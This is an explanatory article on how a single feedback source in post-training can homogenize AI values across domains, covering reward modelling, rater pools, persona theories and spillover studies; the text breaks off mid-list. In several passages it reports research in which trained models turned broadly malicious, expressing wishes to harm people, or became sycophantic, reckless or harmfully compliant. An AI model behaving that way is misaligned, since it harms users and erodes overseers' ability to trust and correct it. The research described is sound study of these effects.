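# Value homogenization when one feedback source shapes AI behaviour in many domains

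## Post-training, feedback sources and three kinds of sameness

Value homogenization is a loss of variety in the values expressed by one AI model, by many models, or by the people who use them. A value here is a standard that guides choices across situations, such as honesty, caution or respect for other people's decisions. A value is easiest to see when it conflicts with another, such as when an honest answer would be unkind.

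Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect a limited number of judgments on some kinds of request, and training on those judgments shapes how a model responds to every kind. When the judgments come from a single feedback source, such as one group of paid raters or one automated judge, that source's standards can affect the model's responses in domains (kinds of subject or task) that the source never judged. For example, people paid to compare summaries and short stories may influence how a chatbot talks about medicine or politics.

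### From pretraining to preference optimization

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model can continue a sermon, a rant or a tax form with equal ease, because people of every sort wrote that text. This breadth is a problem for anyone who wants a useful assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should be able to recognize but should not assert in half of its answers. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, narrows what the model could write to what it ordinarily will write.

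Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and developers train the model to imitate them. Good examples are slow to write, and Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The next stage therefore uses preference data, which consists of records of which of two or more answers to a prompt (a user's request) a judge preferred.

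No judge can compare every answer that a model will ever produce. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judges' choices and give any answer a score. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, P is the probability that a judge picks A, and r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718, turns the difference r(A) − r(B) into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would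 change nothing. The formula has one r and no term for who was judging, so it assumes that a single hidden scale of quality lies behind all the choices. It therefore treats two raters with opposed convictions much like one rater who wavers.

Preference optimization then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, and Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it has seen, and without a restraint the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The best possible result of training with such a penalty has an exact form:

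$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x, y)\big)$$

In this formula x is a prompt and y a possible answer. π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model (the "policy") gives that answer, and p₀(y | x) is the base probability, the one the model assigned to it before this stage began. The score is r(x, y), and exp means e raised to the power in brackets. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right side has to be divided by its total over all answers to make the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β (beta) means a weaker pull towards the base model. One extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 150 when β is 5. (Rafailov and colleagues write 1/β where this formula has β, so a larger β in their notation means a stronger pull towards the base model.) An answer with a base probability of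 zero stays at zero whatever its score, because this kind of optimization only reweights the answers the base model could already give.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that developers don't need a separate reward model. Their method rearranges the second formula so that the score becomes a function of the language model's probabilities, then fits those probabilities directly to the comparisons. This is simpler and takes less compute, but both methods assume a single scale.

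### Who supplies the judgments

Feedback has traditionally come from paid raters. It can also come from users, who press a thumbs-up button or choose between two versions of an answer. A developer can use a reward model that someone else trained, ask another AI model to judge, or write a specification of good conduct for a human or AI judge to apply. In mathematics and coding, an automatic check is often enough, since it can test whether an answer is right or a program runs, but no comparable check exists for tact or fairness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, credits rewards verified by automatic checks with an important part in recent reasoning models.

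InstructGPT is a clear historical example of how few people can stand behind one of these sources. It was OpenAI's 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in unusual detail how it was made. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The contractors wrote example answers for a set of about 13,000 training prompts. For another set of about 33,000, they ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model trained on those rankings then scored answers to about 31,000 customer prompts for which the team collected no human labels. OpenAI set the weight of the penalty at 0.02, which corresponds to a β of 50 in the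 formula above, so the pull towards the earlier model was in principle weak, though the formula describes the end point of ideal training, which a finite run need not reach.

Most of the prompts used in the contractors' rankings came from customers trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website, and more than 96% of the whole dataset was in English. Nearly half of the customers' requests were for a piece of writing; the rest were for answers to questions, ideas, chat, rewriting or summaries. Only about 1% of the reward model's training prompts were requests for a moral judgment, and about 8% for an opinion. Any values the reward model encoded therefore came mostly from comparisons of responses to ordinary writing tasks.

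The evidence about who the contractors were is thinner than later citations suggest. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey, of whom 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that roughly half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi. That may be true, but the figure comes from this survey, which fewer than half of the contractors answered.

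How the contractors were selected probably matters more than their nationality. OpenAI's researchers labelled test material themselves and favoured candidates who agreed with them, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement both on which texts were sensitive and on which outputs were better. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. During training, the instructions ranked helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but the team reversed that order for the final evaluation. The instructions therefore did much to determine how conflicts between these values were resolved, whatever the forty contractors might have thought privately.

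Two contractors who judged the same pair agreed about 73% of the time. Because of cost, most comparisons had only one judge, so the data can't show where contractors would have disagreed on those pairs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to "a specific group of people", not to human values in general. They also divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on, so individual quirks made little difference. But all these contractors had passed the same screening. A second set of unscreened raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but they came from the same vendors, so these results provide little evidence about people outside that labour market.

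*WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, also relied on a small pool. Its demonstrations and comparisons came from 56 contractors, five of whom produced about half of the data.

Collecting feedback has since become an industry. Lambert describes contracts in which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, once buyer and vendor have agreed on long, detailed instructions. A small contract costs around $500,000. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, says that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people hired to train AI. They write prompts, ideal answers and exhaustive criteria for judging answers. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post, quotes the newspaper's report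 that Google contracts thousands of workers through GlobalLogic to rate and moderate the output of its AI products, including the chatbot Gemini. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 also includes the feedback that users send through thumbs and feedback buttons.

These numbers are far above forty, but a head count is a poor measure of variety. Thousands of people who apply one client's criteria may disagree less than a dozen who apply their own. Some raters may also leave the judging to AI, and a hundred raters who consult the same chatbot provide much less variety than a hundred independent judges. In *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, Schwartz (2026) relays a finding by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost the work because they had used AI to do it.

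Outsiders know little beyond this. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, including their instructions to data workers. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but most of the developers covered a year earlier also scored lower.

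### Three meanings of homogenization, and bias

The word "homogenization" covers several different things in this field, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Value homogenization can mean three things. First, one value can appear across many domains in a single model, as when a model's advice is cautious about money, medicine, travel and software alike. Second, the range of answers to one question can narrow, so that someone who asks the same open question a hundred times gets the same view each time. Such consistency is desirable in arithmetic and is a loss only where reasonable answers differ. Third, different models, perhaps from rival companies, can express similar values. This third meaning is close to what researchers call algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar algorithms.

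An invented example shows how they differ. Two models, M and N, answer two questions 100 times each: whether to leave a secure job to start a business, and whether to try an experimental treatment. Every answer is either cautious or bold. The table shows how many of each model's 100 answers to each question are cautious.

| What occurs | M, career | M, treatment | N, career | N, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
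| One value across domains only | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Narrowed range only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Similar models only | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

In the top row, M leans towards caution on both subjects and N towards boldness on both. Each model applies one value across domains, but the two models differ and users still get both kinds of answer. In the middle row, each model gives only one answer to each question, but M is cautious about careers and bold about treatment, while N is the reverse. Neither model applies one value to both subjects, and the two models don't match. In the bottom row, M and N are indistinguishable, but both give mixed answers and neither leans the same way on the two subjects.

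Each kind of sameness therefore needs its own test. Repeating one question to one model can reveal only a narrowed range of answers. Detecting a value that runs across domains requires testing several domains, and detecting similarity between models requires testing several models. Fixing one kind of sameness can also create another. If the developers of M and N each restored a mixture of answers in the middle row, the two models might end up with the same mixture, and so become similar where they previously differed.

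Still, a single feedback source could produce all three kinds of sameness at once. If one pool of raters rewarded caution wherever it appeared, a large β drove out the minority answer, and two companies bought their data from that pool, every entry in the table would approach 100. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients of the same supplier, Mercor, but that doesn't establish that they received the same data, or judgments from the same people.

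Bias is a separate matter because it concerns the direction of a view, not its variety. If every entry in the table were 100, the loss of variety would be the same as if every entry were 0, but the bias would be opposite. Casper and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT models became more politically biased after training on human feedback. That result leaves open whether the models' answers also became more alike. A model could also have no political tilt and still give every user the same centrist answer.

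## Why judgments in one domain decide behaviour in others

A reward model scores any answer to any prompt, including prompts on subjects that no judge considered. InstructGPT's reward model had learned from very few moral questions, but it would have scored an answer about euthanasia just as it would a summary. Many scoring rules can give the same scores to everything the judges saw and different scores to other answers, which researchers call underdetermination or underspecification. Which rule the model learns therefore has to depend on something other than the human judgments.

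### A reward with two features

Imagine a reward model that registers only two features of an answer. Caution is 1 if the answer advises against a risk and 0 if it doesn't. Deference is 1 if the answer leaves the decision to a professional and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_c \times \text{caution} + w_d \times \text{deference}$$

All the judges' comparisons concern medicine, and each compares an answer that has both features with one that has neither. For example, the cautious answer about chest pain sends the user to a doctor, while the bold one recommends a home remedy and mentions no doctor. The difference in score is therefore the sum of the two features' weights. If the judges pick the cautious answer 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when that sum is about 2, because sigmoid(2) is about 0.88.

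The labels don't determine how the total weight of 2 is divided between the two features. Weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit the labels perfectly, and so does (3, −1), which makes deference count against an answer. A million more medical comparisons would give a more exact estimate of the sum, but only comparisons that separate the two features could show how it is divided.

When several sets of weights fit equally well, a common tie-breaker is to choose the smallest, measured by the sum of their squares. Developers sometimes impose this rule deliberately, but in a case this simple, a model that starts with weights of zero and learns in small steps reaches the same solution without it. The sum of squares is 2 for (1, 1), 4 for (2, 0) and 10 for (3, −1), so the smallest-weight solution is (1, 1).

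That answer assumes that both features are equally easy to pick up. In practice a reward model starts life as a pretrained language model, and it has to find caution and deference in that model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. Suppose the base model represents deference three times as strongly, so that the signals are 1 for caution and 3 for deference. The labels now require

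$$v_c + 3v_d = 2$$

where the v's are the weights on the internal signals. The smallest solution is 0.2 for caution and 0.6 for deference. Since the deference signal is three units strong, deference adds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the score, and caution adds only 0.2. A strong signal can move the score with little weight, so a rule that keeps weights small loads most of the work onto it.

Now a user asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business. Answer P cautiously advises keeping the job until the business earns enough to live on, but it shows no deference because it mentions no professional. Answer Q defers to an accountant but isn't cautious, since it advises resigning tomorrow if the accountant approves the plan.

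| Weights (caution, deference) | Medicine: chance of preferring the cautious, deferential answer | Careers: chance of preferring Q to P |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0.2, 1.8) | 88% | 83% |
| (3, −1) | 88% | 2% |

These three reward models give identical results on any test that uses the medical comparisons, but on careers one is indifferent, one favours resigning and one strongly favours staying. Preference optimization then widens this difference. With weights of (0.2, 1.8), Q scores 1.6 points more than P, which multiplies the odds of Q over P by about 5 when β is 1 and by about 3,000 when β is 5. The judges' feedback would then have helped to produce a chatbot that tells people to quit their jobs, even though the judges rewarded caution in nearly nine out of ten cases.

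### What fills the gap in practice

The toy case assumes that networks rely on whatever they can extract easily. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) supports this assumption with experiments on classifiers of images and of artificial data. The experiments independently varied a feature's predictivity, or how well it predicts the correct label, and its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. Deep networks relied on available features more than the statistics justified, and availability could outweigh predictivity. In that respect the toy case understates the effect, since its two features predicted the labels equally well and availability only decided between them.

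*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed almost identically on data like their training data. On unfamiliar data their scores diverged, and they diverged more between reward models whose pretraining had started from different random seeds. The language models trained against them became closely tuned to the particular reward model used, so the random seed used to pretrain the reward model affected the finished system's behaviour.

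In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe how training can reinforce qualities that nobody meant to reward. They treat the score as a sum of terms, one for each concept that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. A concept that merely correlates with the judges' choices also gets a term, so optimization makes it more common too. To test ways of preventing such unintended effects, they first created some deliberately. They altered about 5% of the data in both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization so that the example answers and the preferred answers showed a trait such as formality, overconfidence or avoidance of conflict. The resulting versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B displayed each trait on ordinary test prompts. Countermeasures such as subtracting a score for the trait from the reward then made it much rarer, though the size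 of the reduction depended on the trait and the method.

An accident at OpenAI shows this process at full scale. ChatGPT once let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward for playing it well. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this reward also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. Developers applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers without those instructions. This was probably partly because the model's own goblin-filled answers went into later training data. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. This example involves a verbal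 tic rather than a value, and the tic is far easier to notice than a slight excess of deference would be.

### Deep values and shallow preferences

When a person's choices fit both a moral value and a trivial preference, a language model could carry either one over to a new case. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which one it carries over by making the two coincide and then separating them. The deep values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and repairing past wrongs, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and universalism. The shallow preferences were 20 pairs of opposites that human raters had judged trivial and neutral, such as formal and informal address.

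In each trial, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one imaginary user. For example, the user might always pick a formal AI agent that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The score is the share of predictions that pick the agent with the value the user chose before. The scenarios span eight fields, including healthcare, finance and law.

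Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all released by spring 2025, followed the value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials. All nine scored below the 50% expected by chance, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models generally did no better than smaller ones in the same family. More examples did not help either, as the toy case suggests, because 40 choices in which value and style coincide are no more informative about which one matters than five are. Results varied by value. Models followed tradition 51% of the time, and they tended to follow values they rated as distinctive. This hints that availability matters here too, though the correlation is exploratory.

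Asking the models to reason in writing before answering lowered the overall rate to 25%, apparently because their reasoning focused on surface features. Explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33%. The texts were clear enough that when Ashkinaze and colleagues told people which value a user held, those people predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time. Models also did well when told which values the options embodied, so they seem to struggle to infer the value from the choices.

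The 30% figure measures how the models lean when there is no right answer, so it isn't a failure rate. By design, the examples don't show whether the user cares about harm or formality, and a person might reasonably predict formality too. All nine models leaned the same way, though the evidence was evenly split. The figure is indirect evidence about what training on preference data would do, because it comes from examples placed in a prompt, which leave a model's weights unchanged.

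### Values that reward models inherit

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about training. The study started from two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the models scored answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

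To check whether this was due to chance, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They gave each model 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and ranked the scores it assigned to words from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. The main dictionary covers two broad dimensions of human motivation, agency (individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love").

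Llama-based models ranked agency words (such as "freedom") higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words (such as "love") higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing in the world, so differences in how common the words are seem unlikely to explain it. The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43), conventionally a medium effect. Among the ten highest-scoring words in the whole vocabulary, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they favoured agency only relative to Gemma-based models.

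The results were less clear with a second dictionary, of moral terms. When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference in care words clearly reversed when the models were asked about the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher under both questions, so that difference may have more to do with the words than with the value.

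Christian and colleagues then looked for the source. They measured how probable each word was as an answer from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, without using a reward model. The same split between agency and communion appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those that had only been pretrained. The researchers also inverted the formula for preference optimization. If training multiplies a base probability by an exponential of the score, then the score that would convert one model into another can be calculated from the ratio of their probabilities. They weighted this implied score so that only words the models might really produce would count. For converting the smallest Gemma into Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first among some 85,000 word pieces, and "Love" ranked last apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama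 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues also tested whether enough human preference data would remove the difference. They trained their own reward models from the small Gemma and Llama base models with identical settings, using either about 77,000 comparisons from one collection or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. In the run with 77,000, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stayed the same. The choice of collection mattered little, but more data helped, and the two versions came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons.

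Two results suggest that even 100,000 comparisons may be too few to remove the base model's influence. Reward models built on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned further towards communion than Gemma's did, and they still differed from the others after 106,000 comparisons. Another team trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a striking gap remained between them. That team's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too, so this result doesn't show that ordinary training would leave such a gap.

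The controlled runs used small models, of two and three billion parameters, and one-word answers are only a small part of what a chatbot writes. It is also unclear how many of the comparisons involved agency or communion. The gap may have persisted because few did, leaving the judges' views on it unexpressed. It would be more worrying if many did and the gap persisted despite the judges' feedback. Either way, one feedback source produced different values in different base models. The reverse should also hold, so developers who hire entirely different judges but start from the same base model may get reward models with similar leanings wherever the judges gave no feedback.

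### A character or a rule

So far this section has explained behaviour in other domains by separate features, each with its own weight. Another hypothesis is that training selects a whole character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns in pretraining to imitate all the kinds of people and fictional beings that appear in its text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They work at Anthropic and credit the idea to several earlier writers.

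The formal statement in *The persona selection model* is Bayesian: it treats training as evidence that shifts probabilities between hypotheses. In symbols,

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; P(\text{character}) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{character})$$

Suppose a model learns three characters in pretraining: a family doctor, a timid clerk and a daredevil. The doctor and the clerk would each give a cautious, deferential answer to a medical question 90% of the time, and the daredevil 30% of the time. Training on ten such answers cuts the daredevil's odds against either of the others by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, but leaves the odds between the doctor and the clerk unchanged. The doctor might encourage a well-planned career change that the clerk would never risk, so the medical answers still don't determine what career advice the model will give. Even so, selecting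 a character affects more than medical advice, because each character brings traits that appeared nowhere in the training answers, such as a doctor's discretion or a clerk's respect for rank.

The hypothesis therefore predicts that seemingly unrelated behaviours will spread together if the same sort of person would do both. Marks and colleagues cite emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In the best-known case, models trained to write insecure computer code began to express a wish to harm people. In a milder case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds claimed that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The hypothesis also predicts that training on the same answer will have a different effect if the context changes what the answer reveals about the speaker. When researchers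 altered the prompts to ask for insecure code explicitly, training on that code no longer made the model broadly malicious. A purely feature-by-feature account would need a further assumption to explain this.

Models' internal activations also provide evidence. Lambert defines a persona vector as a model's average activation when it displays a trait minus its average activation when it doesn't. Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 with traits such as evil, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, activations shift along the same vectors whether the trait comes from training data, an instruction or examples in the prompt. This is what we would expect if training moves a model towards characters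 it could already play.

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour unlike that of any person or character in the pretraining text would count against the hypothesis. They attribute apparent cases, such as a model's claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the model playing a capable character badly. This may be right, but a theory that can attribute any strange behaviour to poor acting is hard to refute. They also don't claim that the Assistant is a single consistent character or that it explains everything a model does, and one of their experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. Claude completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the pretrained version typically gave the two about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences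 had apparently influenced what the model wrote as the user.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that harm faded with distance from the training data, whereas the simplest form of the hypothesis suggests that a malicious character should be malicious about everything. They trained models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then scored the models' answers to 822 varied prompts. The further a prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. The correlation would probably be weaker for single prompts, since Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in small groups and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result.

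They also compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models instructed to be evil. The trained models showed the usual decline with distance, while the instructed ones showed almost no relationship on average. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't the adoption of a general evil persona. But the instructed models varied widely, with a correlation of −0.66 for one, much the same as after training, and +0.69 for another. Recasting advice as code or code as advice, without changing the content, also cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. A reader would infer the same bad character from either version, so this result is harder for the hypothesis to explain than the decline with distance.

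Surface features of the training data, such as answer length, can also make a model's character seem to change. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model alternately on risky and on safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to undo the harm from the risky advice, and further risky advice then had little effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and risky advice could make the model behave badly again.

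How far a behaviour spreads from one subject to others depends partly on the trait. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic on one subject, then measured the trait on others. After a statistical transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the rate on an untrained subject rose in a straight line with the rate on the trained one. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models, whatever the learning rate or length of training. Sycophancy learned on legal questions appeared about as often on finance, security and sport, as we would expect if training had changed the model's character. Unsafe advice spread less completely, and its spread depended on which layers of the network the training altered, which a change of character would not predict. When training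 altered only the last three layers, a model could become just as reckless about medicine as when it altered other layers, but stay safer about home repairs.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, amend this account to accommodate some of the variation. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions, which influences every other role the model plays. The effects of training should therefore spread widely if it alters the default, but stay within a role that is distant from it. They trained 120 models on four behaviours, including sycophancy and mentioning goblins, under 15 opening instructions. The further an instruction had moved the model's activations from the default before training, the more the new behaviour was limited to that instruction. The correlation was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59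 for the other.

In an intervention, Zhao and colleagues first used unrelated web text to teach a model to answer under a "playful" instruction just as it would by default, then trained it to be sycophantic under that instruction. Without the first step, sycophancy was 26 percentage points more common under the playful instruction than elsewhere. With it, the difference was under 6 points. If they are right, the ordinary practice of collecting feedback on a model in its everyday role is close to the most effective way to spread one group's judgments across domains.

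## Training one value and measuring the rest

When a judge rewards a model for one value or trait, others may change too, an effect called spillover. For example, training a model to be more cautious could also make it less candid or more obedient. Two studies from October 2026 each measured spillover by training models on one value or trait at a time, then testing for changes in dozens of others.

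### Sixty-six values from one constitution

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) takes its values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, a long description of how the model should behave. Another team had already split the document into 211 separate behaviours. Liu and colleagues used an AI model to discard behaviours that a single exchange couldn't reveal and those whose opposite a model would refuse to produce. They then removed duplicates by hand, which left 66 values. These are much narrower than "honesty" or "caution". Examples are giving honest feedback on creative work, keeping quiet about one's own political opinions, and fixing only the bug the user asked about.

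Liu and colleagues gathered training data from six public collections, about 335,000 comparisons between two answers. An AI judge assessed which answer in each pair better served each value, and 82% of the pairs clearly favoured one answer on at least one value. The researchers assigned each pair to at most one value, which produced 49 separate sets of 4,000 pairs, one for each value. The other 17 values had too little data.

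For each set, they then trained fresh copies of four open models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization, a method from Rafailov and colleagues that needs no reward model. Each model had first learned to follow instructions from about 20,000 examples chosen to involve none of the 66 values. In a second series of runs, they instead used supervised fine-tuning, with 5,000 synthetic examples per value.

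A set of answer pairs chosen to train one value also rewards others, because the more candid answer in a pair may also be the less preachy one. Some of the spillover therefore comes from the data rather than from any link between the values inside the model.

The team measured the results with ConflictScope, a method that Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*. It generates scenarios in which two values support different actions. In one, a gardener expecting frost demands a yes or no on whether to prune the roses today, although published advice conflicts. The test contained 11,188 such scenarios. An AI model scored how well each response served the values at stake. The tested model's adherence to a value was its average score, from 0 to 1, across all scenarios involving that value.

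The spillover score compares adherence before and after training:

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[6pt] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

Here v₁ is the value trained, v₂ is the value measured, and a and a′ are the adherence to v₂ before and after training. Suppose a model's adherence to political reticence starts at 0.6. If training on honest feedback raises it to 0.7, the model has closed a quarter of the remaining gap of 0.4, so G is 0.25. If adherence instead falls to 0.45, the model has lost a quarter of its initial adherence, so G is −0.25. G depends strongly on the starting point, since the same rise of 0.1 from 0.9 to 1 would give the maximum G of 1.

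For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on preference data, the average score on the trained value was 0.33. The average effect on other values, ignoring direction, was 0.18. This probably overstates the typical side effect, because random errors in either direction raise an average that ignores signs. The most negative effect was −0.79, which means that training on one value reduced the model's adherence to another by about four fifths.

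The pattern of spillover was similar across models. The score tables of any two models trained by the same method had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.94. Two companies that trained different base models on the same comparisons would therefore probably shift many untargeted values in the same directions. This is compatible with the finding by Christian and colleagues that base models keep different leanings after identical training, because two models can shift in the same direction from different starting points. The correlation between preference training and supervised fine-tuning was only 0.58 to 0.69.

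### Predicting spillover before training

Training a separate model for every value takes a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues tested ways of predicting spillover. Each method represents a value as a vector, a list of numbers, and predicts more positive spillover between values whose vectors point in similar directions. They evaluated each method by the rank correlation between this similarity and the measured scores.

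Vectors computed from the values' written definitions barely predicted spillover, with a correlation of 0.05. This is probably because a definition's wording reflects its subject matter, while spillover depends on what the model does. For example, two of the constitution's values mention professionals, but one is to encourage over-reliant users to consult them and the other is to give substantive medical information instead of a referral. Conversely, the definitions of fixing only the requested bug and refraining from moralizing share no vocabulary, but both behaviours could amount to doing only what the user asked. Consistent with this explanation, predictions improved substantially when the researchers applied the same software to example answers that served or violated each value.

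The model's internal activations gave the best predictions, with correlations of up to 0.45. Liu and colleagues computed a persona vector for each value from example answers that supported or opposed it. Using the actual training pairs instead of other examples helped only slightly.

No similarity-based method could reach a correlation of 1, because similarity is symmetrical and spillover isn't. Training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. Liu and colleagues found the ceiling by averaging the two directions in each table and correlating the result with the original table, which gave 0.89. Squaring the correlations shows roughly how much variation each accounts for, about 20% for the activations and 79% for the ceiling. Activations, the best method, therefore account for only about a quarter of the variation that a symmetrical predictor could. The ceiling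 also makes spillover look more symmetrical than it is. Even if the two directions were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.7, because each entry makes up half of its own average.

The same vectors helped predict how well training on several values would hold up. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated the set into the model's conversations, as if the model had written it, and followed it with a user's request to hear more. The more similar the vectors for a set's values were, the more often the model returned to those values, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written definitions was not significantly related to how often it did so.

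A developer who wants values that survive pressure therefore has some reason to choose similar ones, which would favour a narrower set. But the result may simply reflect how much training data each value received. Each set had 12,000 training pairs, so if its six values are nearly the same, the model gets almost 12,000 examples of one value instead of 2,000 examples of each of six.

### Twenty-four traits and four ways to induce them

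Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, chose 24 traits from psychology and AI safety. Some are desirable, such as cooperation and caring about the user. Others are worrying, such as narcissism, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests, which here means giving practical help with harming, sabotaging or retaliating against a particular person or group. The list also includes styles of moral reasoning and a tendency to claim sentience.

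The researchers induced each trait in up to four ways:

- an instruction to show the trait
- eight examples placed in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
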